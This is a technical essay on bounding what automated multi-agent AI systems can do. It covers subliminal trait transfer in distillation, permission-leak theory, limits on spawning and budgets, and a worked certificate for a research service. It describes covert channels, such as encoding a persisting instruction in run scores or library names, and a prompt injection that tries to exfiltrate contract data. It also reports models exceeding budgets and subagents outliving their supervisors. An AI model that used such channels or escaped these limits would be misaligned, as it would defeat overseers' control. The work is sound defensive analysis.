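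In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a more important limit on transfer: it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA is a form of training that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the model's weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to them. The rank is the number of columns in the first matrix and rows in the second, and it determines how much the addition can express. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles.

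The effect also depended on the student seeing the same prompt in training and testing. At rank 32, a student trained and tested with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers, up from 8.9 per cent before training. When tested with no prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 per cent.

These findings suggest that hidden transfer is fragile, but they don't rule it out in practice. LoRA is widely used, and developers may well keep the same default prompt in training and deployment. The original study also found strong effects when it used OpenAI's training service. That service's method isn't public, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies there.

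Other work makes the boundary harder to draw. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight new training tasks it tried with a Qwen model, and reports a method that can detect and prevent it without harming task performance. The original study found little or no transfer between different base models. More recent research, cited in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), reports transfer between models of different sizes and architectures, often stronger in one direction than the other.

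### A preference for deleting things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a tendency to delete things when a reversible action would do, which is much closer to an aim than a favourite animal is. They trained a teacher model on 150 tasks in which deletion was correct, then had it write plans for 400 harmless tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. A filter discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "purge" or named a destructive tool. They trained a student model on the remaining plans, then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

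| Model | Chose a destructive action first | Multi-step runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The first column comes from tests where the model only wrote a plan, and the second from simulated environments where its tool calls took effect. The middle row matters because training on short, decisive plans makes a student more likely to act at once, whatever its teacher preferred. The gap between the last two rows is therefore better evidence of transfer than the gap from the original model.

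Results varied greatly between training runs. The three students that averaged 35.5 per cent scored 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent. A language model added to audit the data removed only one of 1,200 plans and didn't reduce the transfer. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter itself may carry information, because which tasks survive it depends on what the teacher was inclined to delete. They couldn't confirm this, and larger models still transferred the tendency when the filter kept most of their data.

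All the training used LoRA, so the objection from Nief and colleagues still applies. These results do complicate it, because Nief and colleagues saw no transfer of preferences in Llama 3.1, the model in which Dang and colleagues found their main effect. But the tasks differ, since plans for using tools are much more closely related to a habit of deletion than random numbers are to a preference for wolves, and the prompts still listed the destructive tools.

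The students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions against destroying things. Dang and colleagues also trained teachers to delete only after a trigger phrase. These teachers' students didn't inherit the conditional behaviour, although the teachers had learned it less strongly. The experiments therefore support the claim that weights can carry a tendency from one model to the next, but there is still no evidence that they can carry a plan in this way.

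To certify the system, the analyst should draw an arrow from any model that produces training data to every model that learns from it, and keep the arrow even if a filter checks the data. Developers can break the path by using data from elsewhere, but they then give up the cheap data that makes automated research attractive. They can also require each new version to pass a check before it enters service. Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave on ambiguous tasks. Such tests can still miss a narrow aim. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* cites work in which audits without access to a model's internals largely failed to find a secret loyalty that researchers had trained into the model.

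### Telling an aim from a habit

The graph can show that a line in the notes will reach tomorrow's planner, but not whether today's planner wrote it for a purpose. Causal influence diagrams are an attempt to represent such purposes. They use arrows for causal links, as ordinary causal graphs do, but also mark some nodes as decisions and others as utilities, the quantities a decision-maker tries to increase. The modeller has to know which nodes are decisions and which are utilities to mark them.

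*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that modellers often assume a causal model of an agent with little justification, which can lead to mistakes in a safety analysis. It formally defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. From this definition it derives algorithms for discovering agents from empirical data and for translating between causal models and influence diagrams.

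Suppose two planners both write "keep asking this supplier" every day. One copies the line from a fixed template. The other learned in training that repeated requests lead to discounts. Their graphs and notes can be identical. Now suppose the supplier starts raising its price after every request. If the second planner would adapt and stop asking, while the first would continue, only the second counts as an agent with respect to the requests.

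An analyst could not tell the planners apart by observing them under the original conditions. The analyst has to change the effects of the requests and see what happens, or know how each planner came to write the line. Knowing how a model was trained is especially important when its weights are fixed, because a running copy may not respond to the change even though training under the new conditions would have produced a different policy.

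Researchers disagree about whether a system's history should count in deciding if it is an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) contrasts its approach with an agent-discovery algorithm whose definition of an agent depends on how the system was created. Its own approach would be to examine only the machine and look for a consistent way to interpret its internal states as beliefs and actions in a decision problem with hidden information. Even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation, so a system can be an agent in this sense without any path to action.

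We can certify that an aim cannot persist without settling whether a template or a learned strategy would preserve it. The template can preserve a request as effectively as a learned strategy can, and cutting the write route stops both from passing anything on. The distinction matters more if the cut is incomplete. A planner that adapts may find the remaining route, for example by asking the supplier for reminders, while one that copies a template will probably fail to save its note.

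### Tropisms and a system's will

A system may also keep moving in one direction without storing a goal anywhere, a tendency Drexler calls a tropism. He finds a counterpart in an economy of AI services to each subgoal that Bostrom expects a wide range of agents to share. Software can best avoid being scrapped by providing something valuable without disrupting its own operation. Security services protect the functions of other services but still let developers replace those services. Services gain resources by being valuable to people, but also through fraud and theft.

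Drexler says that describing these tendencies as a will is like attributing a will to an ecosystem or an economy, which he allows can be a useful perspective. He rejects the argument that a diffuse system would turn itself into a wilful agent to pursue its subgoals, calling it essentially circular because it assumes that the system already acts on goals of its own.

None of this addresses an aim that persists because it is saved in a particular memory store. The price watcher's aim can persist with only a note, a timer and a planner that follows the note. This doesn't require the price watcher or the wider economy of services to want anything. Drexler's memory-free copies would leave fewer places where such an aim could be stored, but developers now routinely give agents memory. He also acknowledges that the separation between levels can collapse, for example in a learning system that can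 read and write to the internet and has the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts.

An analyst can often distinguish the two cases by clearing the stores. If the planner stops pursuing the supplier once its notes are gone, the notes were sustaining the aim. A tropism would return, because it comes from incentives around the system, such as what customers pay for and which versions developers keep. Removing a single connection would not stop it, so the limit has to apply to the money and computing power available to the whole system.

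## Spawned tasks and permissions that spread

The graphs in earlier sections had a fixed set of components, so an analyst could draw them once and search them. Many agents, however, can change their own graph while they run. A planner may start subagents, pass on its permissions, install a new tool, or write and run a program. In the notation of *When Child Inherits* (2026), an agent *a* with the "spawn" permission can create a new agent *b*, which adds the node *b* and the edge *a* → *b* to the graph. The settings for *b*'s role, permissions, type of memory and lifespan take effect when it is created.

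An email tool that the planner cannot reach now may therefore be reachable in an hour. The analyst has to work out which graphs the current one can turn into, and whether any of them breaks a stated limit. Researchers first studied this question in the 1970s, for processes and files in an operating system.

### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented a system's permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject that can act, such as a process, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects also have columns, because other subjects can act on them. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject has over the column's object. The table holds the same information as a capability graph, where each filled cell becomes an arrow from the row's subject to the column's object.

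The model also has a list of commands that change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they all are, performs a fixed series of operations. These can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command for sharing files checks that a process owns a file and then enters "read" in another process's cell for that file. An analyst could describe spawning in the same way, with a command that checks for the "spawn" right, creates a subject and gives the parent rights over it.

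A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Deliberate sharing also counts as a leak, so Harrison and colleagues advise removing any trusted subjects who could pass on the right but won't. To find out whether a right to deploy software could spread, the analyst would remove the release manager from the table and check whether the remaining subjects could ever add "deploy" to a cell that lacked it.

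### A computer made of permissions

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof builds a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, out of permissions. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a current state. At each move, the current state and the symbol in the cell determine which symbol the head writes, whether it goes one cell left or right, and which state comes next. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state.

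In the proof, each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps them in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject whose cell is under the head has an extra right over itself that stands for the machine's state.

Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z, the head is on the second cell, and the machine is in state *q*. A rule says that on reading X in state *q*, the machine writes Y, moves left and enters state *p*. The matching command tests whether the first subject owns the second, and whether the second has the rights *q* and X over itself. If so, it makes these changes:

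| Subject | Rights over itself before | Rights over itself after |
|---|---|---|
| First | W | W, *p* |
| Second | X, *q* | Y |
| Third | Y | Y |
| Fourth | Z, end | Z, end |

Rightward moves work similarly. The "end" right marks the last subject, and if the head moves past that subject, the command creates a new one to extend the tape. At most one command applies at any time, so the table has to follow the machine move by move. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A general test for leaks would therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

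No developer would set up permissions like this on purpose, but the proof requires only commands that check a few rights and can create new subjects. An agent framework with spawning could easily have such commands. Harrison and colleagues add that there is a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide the question for every starting table.

The proof leaves open whether an analyst can show that a particular system is safe. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, says people often misread the proof as ruling this out, and that researchers have found at least three protection systems for which safety is decidable. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to designing a programming language. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, so designers choose their grammars from a class they can check. Agent developers could choose their rules for spawning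 and sharing in the same way.

### Restrictions that make the question decidable

The first two results in this table come from Harrison and colleagues. The others come from later work that Bishop summarises in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*.

| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Every command performs a single operation | Yes |
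| No command creates anything | Yes, but probably in exponential time |
| Nothing is ever deleted, and each command makes one test | Yes |
| Nothing is ever deleted, and each command makes up to two tests | No |
| A child never has more rights than its parent, and no two types of component can each lead to the creation of the other | Yes |

Allowing only one operation per command is too strict for most purposes, because creating a subagent and giving its parent control over it already takes two. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected an error in the 1976 proof of how hard the one-operation case is.

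Banning the creation of new components leaves a finite number of possible tables, so a program could in principle search them all. But with 20 components and five kinds of right, the table has 400 cells and 2,000 possible entries, which gives up to 2^2,000 different tables. Capping the number of agents therefore makes the question decidable, but it doesn't make it easy to answer.

The last restriction suits agents best. A planner could create researchers, and researchers could create testers, but testers could never create planners. This makes it possible to determine where rights can spread, but it doesn't limit the number of components, because a type may still create more of itself.

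### Take and grant

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that protection rules can be simple individually and still interact in very complicated ways. The take-grant model keeps the interactions manageable by fixing the rules in advance, instead of letting each designer write new ones. In Bishop's account, a subject *x* can do four things:

- take: if *x* has the "take" right over *y*, it can acquire any right that *y* has over *z*;
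- grant: if *x* has the "grant" right over *y*, it can give *y* any right that *x* has over *z*;
- create: *x* can make a new component and have any rights over it;
- remove: *x* can give up rights that it has over another component.

Suppose a planner has the take right over a tool registry, so that it can load whatever tools a job needs. The registry holds a right to deploy code to the company's live website. The planner initially has no edge to the website, but it can add one labelled "deploy" by using the take rule once. The registry is a passive object, so no other component has to act. Bishop calls a right stolen if a component obtains it without any of its original holders granting it, and the planner's new right meets that definition.

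A plain search for paths ignores the labels on the arrows, so it would find planner → registry → website even if the planner could only read the registry. In that case the take rule would not apply, and the planner could learn that the right exists but could not acquire it.

The direction of an arrow can also mislead. Suppose a supervisor can deploy code and has the take right over a worker. It looks as though rights can only move up, from the worker to the supervisor. If both cooperate, they can also move down:

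1. The worker creates a folder and has take and grant rights over it.
2. The supervisor takes the grant right over the folder from the worker.
3. The supervisor grants the folder its own right to deploy.
4. The worker takes the right to deploy from the folder.

Each step looks innocent enough, and a supervisor that has read a malicious web page might well cooperate.

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that the model's safety question can be answered quickly. As Bishop explains the test, the analyst first groups subjects connected by take or grant arrows, ignoring the arrows' direction. Each group is called an island, and any member can obtain any right that another member has. Rights can also pass between islands along bridges, which are paths through passive objects whose take and grant arrows follow certain patterns. A right can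 spread to a component if a chain of islands and bridges connects the component to a subject that can obtain the right.

All these conditions concern arrows in the starting graph, so the algorithm doesn't have to check components that don't exist yet, even though subjects can create any number of them. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the starting graph.

The take-grant test is fast, but its rules have no conditions. A subject with the grant right can pass on every right it has, so the model can't describe a planner that may pass on web search but never deployment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", which limit the permissions an agent may grant to others, because an agent may be able to use a permission well without being able to judge which other agents deserve it. The take-grant test would give some false alarms on a system with meta-permissions,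 but it would miss no leaks as long as the system's real rules allowed nothing that the four take-grant rules forbid.

### How a component can obtain a reference

Miller's dissertation describes a way of building software that makes its future graphs easier to bound. In an object-capability system, components can affect one another only by sending messages along references. A reference both identifies a component and carries the permission to use it, and no component can forge one. If a worker has a reference to a deployment tool, it must have obtained it in one of four ways:

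- Initial conditions: the worker had the reference when the system started.
- Parenthood: the worker created the tool.
- Endowment: a component that already had the reference created the worker and supplied the reference at that moment.
- Introduction: a component with references to both the worker and the tool sent the worker a message containing the reference to the tool.

Miller summarises this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links the worker's part of the system to the tool's part, in either direction, no later graph can link them, because no component can introduce one to the other. The reviewer can therefore assume the worst case, in which every component eventually gets a reference to every other component in its connected part, and still certify that the parts stay separate. This holds even when components spawn subagents, because a new subagent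 starts with references from its creator and so belongs to its creator's part.

Most useful systems are connected somewhere. Suppose a gateway is the only link between a group of research agents and the deployment tool. The agents can then get a reference to the tool only if the gateway passes them one. If the gateway is a short, ordinary program, the reviewer can read it and confirm that it forwards text but no references. This is far easier than predicting what every research agent will do.

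The same reasoning applies to code that agents write. Miller's model includes a loader, which makes a new component from code that another component supplies while the system runs. Even if nobody has read that code, it can use only the references it receives. The reviewer can therefore limit the effects of a generated program without understanding it.

This reasoning fails if the environment gives programs access by other routes. In an ordinary command shell, a program can open any file that its user can open by naming it. A coding agent that runs its own scripts in such a shell doesn't need another component to grant it access, so the graph should have an arrow from the agent to everything the user can reach. The reasoning holds if the scripts run in a sandbox that supplies only listed files and connections.

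Passwords and access keys cause a related problem because they are text. Miller treats data as limited by knowledge rather than permission, so anyone who learns or works out a private key has it. If someone leaves a key in a planner's notes file, permission to use the service spreads along data edges, and the diagram needs an arrow to that service from every component that can read the notes. One remedy is to keep keys away from agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called MiniScope, in which an intermediary handles the agent's requests so that the agent never sees a reusable key.

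### Acting through a willing intermediary

Miller distinguishes permission from authority. A component's permissions cover what it can do directly, while its authority covers all the effects it can cause, including through other components. In his example, Bob has no permission to write to a computer's password file, but he has authority to do so because Alice has permission and writes whatever he asks her to.

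Bishop and Snyder's 1979 paper, *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, had already made a similar point about information. Denying a user the right to read a file doesn't prove that the user can't learn its contents. A second user might, for instance, read the file and copy it into a shared mailbox without transferring any rights.

In an agent system, Bob could be a worker whose only permission is to send reports, and Alice could be a supervisor that deploys any code attached to them. A list of permissions would make the worker look harmless. Restricting the worker's permissions would not stop it from getting code deployed unless it could no longer send reports.

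Miller compares several ways to bound what a component might do. Limits based only on permissions are unsafe because they don't cover cases like Bob's. If we assume that every permitted interaction may happen, the resulting limit on authority is safe and easy to compute, but it rules out many acceptable designs. He prefers a limit that also uses what is known about how some components behave, such as that a supervisor never deploys code that hasn't passed its tests.

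That option is less useful when the supervisor is a language model, because an analyst can rarely guarantee how the model will behave. It is safer to assume that the model will do whatever a worker asks, and to put the restriction in ordinary code between the model and the deployment tool. Requiring human approval at that point also works, provided that no path bypasses it.

### Counting the tasks that a task can start

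The number of components can grow without limit even if permissions never spread. Suppose each task can start at most *b* child tasks, and there are at most *d* generations below the first task. The first of these generations has at most *b* tasks, the second at most *b*², and so on, so the largest possible total, including the first task, is 1 + *b* + *b*² + ... + *b*ᵈ.

With three children per task and a depth of four, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 tasks. If each task may spend $1, together they may spend $121. With five children per task and a depth of five, the total is 3,906 tasks.

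The limit on children has to count every child a task starts during its lifetime, including replacements for children that crashed. A rule that allows three children at a time doesn't limit the total, because the task can start another whenever one finishes.

The proof that spawning stops relies on the remaining depth falling with each generation, so children must not be able to raise it. If every task set its own depth, a child that should have a depth of three could give itself four, and so could its child, and spawning would never end, even with only one child per task. The same thing can happen less obviously if a child can write to a queue that starts new top-level tasks, because each of those begins with the full depth.

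A depth limit guarantees that every chain of tasks ends, but it doesn't limit the total number of tasks, because one task could start a million children. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for agents' permissions, includes a type of delegation that limits chains to a fixed length *K*. To bound the total, a developer would also have to limit how many children each task can start.

As with nested loops, a single allowance avoids the multiplication. A top task with an allowance of 100 tasks uses one for itself and divides at most 99 among its children, and each child does the same with its share.

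A parent can copy its permission to read a file to ten children without making any more files readable, but copying a budget increases the total that can be spent. If a parent with a $10 spending limit gives the same limit to each of three children, the four can spend $40 between them, although no child has a higher limit than its parent. To keep the total at $10, the system must either divide the money among them or charge all their spending to one account.

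Tasks that run in parallel can still exceed a shared budget, as parallel calls can. Zhou and Zhang report that a system called Bounded Agents tracks a session's budgets and history, and that its guarantee assumes it decides on requests one at a time.

### Narrowing permissions at every step

Several proposals from 2026 let a parent pass on some or all of its permissions but never add to them. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies this rule to skills that call other skills. It proves, by induction on the length of the chain, that the last skill cannot have a permission the first one lacked. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the system applies the rule when an agent delegates, and no policy can override it. Permissions can also expire, and a delegate may use only those that are still valid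 at every earlier step. An attacker who takes control of one delegate therefore gains no permissions beyond those the agents above it had.

Under this rule, the top task's permissions limit those of every task in the tree, so the analyst doesn't need to know which subagents will exist. The limit covers permissions but not authority, so a worker with almost no permissions may still act through a supervisor that carries out its requests.

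Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built and tested a monitor that enforces the narrowing of permissions from outside the language model. Each agent has a grant that states its purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many more levels of delegation are allowed. A child's grant can't exceed its parent's in any respect, and it must allow fewer levels of delegation.

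In the main example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and an orchestrating agent passes the formatting to a worker. The orchestrator may send data to the user or to an internal destination, but the worker may send it only to the user. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the worker to send the restrictive covenants to an outside address. DelegateGuard blocks the message because that address isn't in the worker's grant. It would also block the orchestrator from creating a worker whose grant included that address.

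The tests combined five kinds of office work, three places to hide malicious instructions and three types of attack, making 45 cases. One open model attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 cases and another in 44. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt, as its design should, because every attack required something outside the grant or used a grant that was no longer valid. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models can't be trusted to refuse than that DelegateGuard is effective. In a separate study of 90 longer runs, the leakage rate fell from 84 to 20 per cent, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

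Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of defence. A monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can't stop an agent from leaking it to a permitted destination that outsiders can observe. For example, an agent with permission to post comments on a public code repository could put a secret in one. A system with such a destination also needs a way to inspect what the agent sends.

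Narrowing permissions as agents pass them on still depends on the first grant being right. DelegateGuard relies on a trusted component to turn the user's request into the first grant, and does not repair one that is too broad. CAPMAS, another system in the survey by Zhou and Zhang, issues tokens that can lose permissions but not gain them as agents pass them on. It chooses the permissions by comparing their meaning with the task, and Zhou and Zhang caution that choosing a scope this way may depend on a model. If the model chooses the wrong scope, the cryptography will still enforce it.

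DelegateGuard's grants limit what a family of agents can affect. They specify a depth but not a number of children or a budget, so developers need separate limits on how many agents there are and what they cost.

### Subagents that outlive their supervisor

Stopping a supervisor doesn't necessarily stop the subagents it has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes subagents that continue "invisibly and ungoverned" after someone terminates their supervisor, and recommends passing the interruption down to them. It also recommends checking authorisation at every privileged action instead of once at the start, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff.

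In DelegateGuard, revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. If a worker is waiting in a queue when the user cancels the job, it can no longer send anything when it wakes up. But revocation blocks only actions that go through the monitor, so the worker might keep calling a language model and running up charges unless the monitor also controls those calls or a separate mechanism stops the worker.

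Subagents with more than one supervisor need a different rule. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA, in which a shared agent remains accessible as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation is valid. This prevents one team from disabling an agent that another team is using. However, cancelling a task may leave some of its subagents active, so the certificate should name every supervisor that must withdraw permission before they stop.

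Object-capability systems can revoke access with a short program called a caretaker. The supervisor gives the worker a reference to the caretaker instead of the tool, and keeps control of a switch. The caretaker forwards the worker's messages to the tool only while the switch is on. According to Miller, some researchers had concluded that capability systems could not revoke access, because they looked only at permissions and ignored what programs like the caretaker do.

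### Checking again after a change

Installing a tool adds a component whose connections the analyst may never have seen. ETDI, another proposal in Zhou and Zhang's survey, requires tool providers to sign and version their tool definitions and declare the permissions each tool needs. An agent could then refuse a changed definition until someone has reviewed it. The signature establishes where the definition came from, but other software still has to keep the tool within its declared permissions. AgentBound does this by restricting the process in which an MCP server runs, which is possible only on a machine the developer controls.

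Xavier and colleagues treat changes during a run, such as adding an agent to a team or altering the rule for who acts next, as a separate threat that Agentproof's checks before deployment do not cover. They suggest that developers either make the workflow immutable or check the graph again after every change. Agentproof can also monitor events during a run, but only on the paths the system takes.

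An immutable workflow is the simplest to certify. It can include subagents if the developer specifies a fixed number of them in advance, but it can't create a new kind of agent for an unexpected job.

Checking again is more flexible, and Agentproof is fast enough to do it often. But if a new agent starts work while the check is still running, it could deploy code before the check finds the problem. The system should therefore build the proposed graph, check it, and make the change only if the graph passes. Every graph that runs will then have passed the same tests as the first one.

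Narrowing a subagent's permissions can make some of these checks unnecessary. Suppose a new subagent's outgoing arrows are a subset of its parent's, and any component that can start it or send it data could already do the same to the parent. Merging the subagent with its parent then turns every path through the subagent into a path that was already in the old graph. So if the old graph had no ungated path to the payment tool, adding the subagent doesn't create one.

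Merging a child into its parent also turns the arrow from parent to child into an arrow from the parent to itself. The old certificate may then no longer cover running time, which now depends on the limits on children and depth. An external tool usually has arrows that its installer never had, so it needs the full check.

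## A worked certificate for a small automated research service

Suppose a company has a service that trains small image classifiers for its own staff. An employee files a request, such as a model that sorts photographs of damaged parcels. The service designs experiments, writes and runs the training programs, and proposes a finished model for the company's website. It has eight parts:

- a job queue, which holds jobs and starts a planner on each one;
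- a planner, which designs experiments and can file new jobs;
- a coder, which turns each experiment into a program;
- a training runner, which executes the coder's programs;
- a reviewer, which writes a report on the best model from each job;
- a human gate, where a release manager reads the report and approves or rejects the model;
- a deployer, which puts approved models on the website;
- a shared notes store, where planners leave text for later.

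Each job has at most 20 planner turns. Each turn can start at most one training run, and the runner gives that run one GPU (a chip used to train models) and stops it after two hours. A job therefore uses at most 20 runs and 40 GPU-hours. The planner, coder and reviewer are language models that run on the company's own machines, so the graph includes no outside providers.

| From | To | Kind of edge | What happens |
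|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Queue | Control and data | An employee files a request |
| Queue | Planner | Control and data | The queue starts a job |
| Planner | Queue | Data | The planner files new jobs |
| Planner | Coder | Control and data | The planner orders a program |
| Coder | Runner | Control and data | The coder submits the program |
| Runner | Planner | Control and data | The result starts the next turn |
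| Runner | Internet | Control and data | The program contacts other computers |
| Internet | Runner | Data | Web pages and software come back |
| Planner | Notes | Data | The planner writes text |
| Notes | Planner | Data | The planner reads text |
| Runner | Reviewer | Control and data | The job's best model goes for review |
| Reviewer | Gate | Control and data | The release manager gets the model and report |
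| Gate | Deployer | Control and data | An approved model goes ahead |
| Deployer | Website | Control and data | The model goes live |

### Faults in the original design

Two of these edges act on the outside world: the deployer's edge to the website and the runner's edge to the internet. The analyst deletes the gate and searches from the employee. The search can't reach the deployer, so no model goes live without passing the gate. But the search reaches the internet by the path employee → queue → planner → coder → runner → internet. A program that the coder wrote could upload files or attack another company's server, and the release manager would see only a report on the finished model.

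The gate needs one more check, because a program might overwrite the model file while the release manager is reading about it. Each approval should include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The deployer should accept only a file with that hash, and accept each approval only once.

A search for strongly connected components finds a single group, made up of the queue, planner, coder, runner, notes and internet. The turn limit bounds the loop from planner to coder to runner and back within one job, but nothing bounds the loop between planner and queue, because each new job starts with 20 fresh turns. Such a gap can be expensive. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents in a research system that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which the company discovered from a $47,000 bill.

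The notes connect one request to the next. The service also has the other connections that let an aim persist, since a planner can start new jobs without an employee and act through the runner.

### Limiting the jobs

The company allows each job at most three child jobs. It also sets a maximum depth of two, so the first job can have children and grandchildren but no further descendants. A request then produces at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 jobs. At 20 runs per job and two GPU-hours per run, that is 260 runs and 520 GPU-hours.

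These figures hold only if no agent can write to the depth counter, so the queue keeps the counter in its own records. For each new job, the queue adds one to the parent job's depth and accepts only the job's text from the planner. Because every request starts at depth zero, filing one requires an employee's login, which no agent may have.

Telling the planner its limits in a prompt would not be enough. Ye and Tan cite research in which language models often exceeded tight token budgets. Their own contracts enforce limits in software, but Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that a single call can still go over budget between checks. The runner avoids this by stopping a program at two hours, even during training.

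Refunds can also break the limit. In Zhu and Wang's example, two workers, A and B, may make one payment each. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the software marks A as failed and returns its unit to the parent. B spends that unit as well, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments on a budget of two, although every allocation looked correct.

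The research service would have the same problem if the queue returned a run to the budget whenever the runner failed to reply. If this happened once to every run while the original programs carried on, a request could use 520 runs and 1,040 GPU-hours. Zhu and Wang's solution is to count an uncertain action against the budget, either until authenticated evidence settles what happened or permanently. In the research service, a run counts as soon as the queue releases it, and the queue returns it to the budget only if the runner confirms that the program never started. As a result, some requests will lose runs to network faults.

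If a planner crashes after 15 of its 20 turns, its replacement gets only the remaining five. The company also keeps a single copy of the queue. Zhu and Wang prove that if a network splits, letting both sides keep access to the same unallocated unit risks both spending it. Dividing the allowance in advance would let both sides continue, but a single queue is simpler for a small service that can tolerate an outage.

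### Disconnecting the runner

The runner loses every outgoing connection, including those to the company's own network. If a program could still reach internal machines, it might submit jobs to the queue or find an employee's login.

Training programs still need data and software libraries, so the company copies an approved set to a read-only disk in advance. A cache that fetched missing libraries on demand would be riskier, because a program could hide a message in the name of the library it asked for. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends attacking every service a model could access during training, including an internet cache, to find such gaps. With a read-only disk, however, any experiment that needs something else has to wait until a person adds it.

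### One byte per run

The company replaces the notes with scores. After each run, the runner saves a one-byte score, a whole number from 0 to 255, that later planners can read. The store has no room for names, times or comments, because each would carry more information.

This narrows the channel but doesn't close it. The coder can write a program that reports any score, so the 260 runs can pass 260 bytes to later requests. With one byte per character, "Ask for more GPU time in every report, and encode this sentence in your scores" takes 78 bytes and would fit three times. A later planner would have to read the numbers as letters, which may be unlikely, but a certificate can't assume it won't. The bytes also accumulate, so ten requests could leave 2,600.

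The runner could calculate the scores itself on test images that the program never sees. The program would then have to make its model worse to hit a chosen score. This would make the channel harder to use, but the limit the analyst can prove would still be 260 bytes.

| What the store keeps | Most that one request can pass on | What later planners can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | No stated limit | Anything earlier planners recorded |
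| Every score, in order | 260 bytes | How results changed over a request |
| Every score, sorted by size | About 64 bytes | The range of results |
| The best score | 1 byte | A target to beat |
| Nothing | 0 bytes | Nothing |

Sorting the scores helps because it removes their original order, which holds most of the information. Even a single byte could select one of 256 plans if later planners already shared a list of them, for example from their training.

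Clearing the store after each request closes this channel, but the service then has to repeat work. Suppose it takes 30 runs to find workable training settings. With free-text notes, the service could find the settings during the first of ten requests and reuse them for the other nine. Without the notes, it would need another 270 runs, or 540 GPU-hours, which is more than the maximum for one request.

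Keeping the scores doesn't prevent most of this loss, because a score doesn't identify the settings that produced it. The scores mainly help a planner judge when a result is good enough to stop. Clearing the store therefore looks like the better choice for many companies, especially as employees can put useful settings in their next request. But if this company values the target and keeps every score in order, its certificate has to include the 260 bytes.

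A program could store information in a file on the runner's disk as well as in the scores, so the company wipes that disk after every request and deletes the request's remaining jobs and unapproved models.

### Checking the repaired graph

The repairs remove the two edges between the runner and the internet and the two between the planner and the notes. They add one edge from the runner to the score store and another from the score store to the planner. The analyst deletes the gate and searches again. The search now reaches the queue, planner, coder, runner, score store and reviewer, but nothing outside the service.

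The graph still has loops, but every loop passes through the planner and uses up a planner turn. A request has at most 260 planner turns, so all the loops end. Each turn uses one call to the planner's model and at most one to the coder's, and each of the 13 jobs ends with one review call. That makes at most 260 + 260 + 13 = 533 calls, or 1,599 attempts if the software tries each call up to three times.

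This doesn't yet limit how long a request can take. If the runs follow one another on a single GPU, 520 GPU-hours take nearly 22 days, and a model can then wait at the gate until the release manager reviews it. The company sets a 30-day deadline for each request. When it passes, separate software stops any remaining work and discards models still waiting for approval.

### The certificate

The certificate begins with the limits and the calculation behind each one.

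| Quantity | Limit per request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 13 | 1 + 3 + 9 |
| Training runs | 260 | 13 jobs × 20 turns |
| Training compute | 520 GPU-hours | 260 runs × 2 GPU-hours |
| Attempts to call a language model | 1,599 | 533 calls × 3 attempts |
| Running time | 30 days | Deadline |
| Deployments | 13, each with its own approval | One model per job |
| Other effects outside the service | None | No path avoids the gate |
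| Information passed to later requests | 260 bytes | 260 runs × 1 byte |

These limits are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Zhu and Wang likewise prove that spending stays within budget if, among other conditions, every protected action goes through a gateway and records survive crashes. They test the design by crashing its processes, but make no claim about production systems. The limits for the research service depend on seven assumptions.

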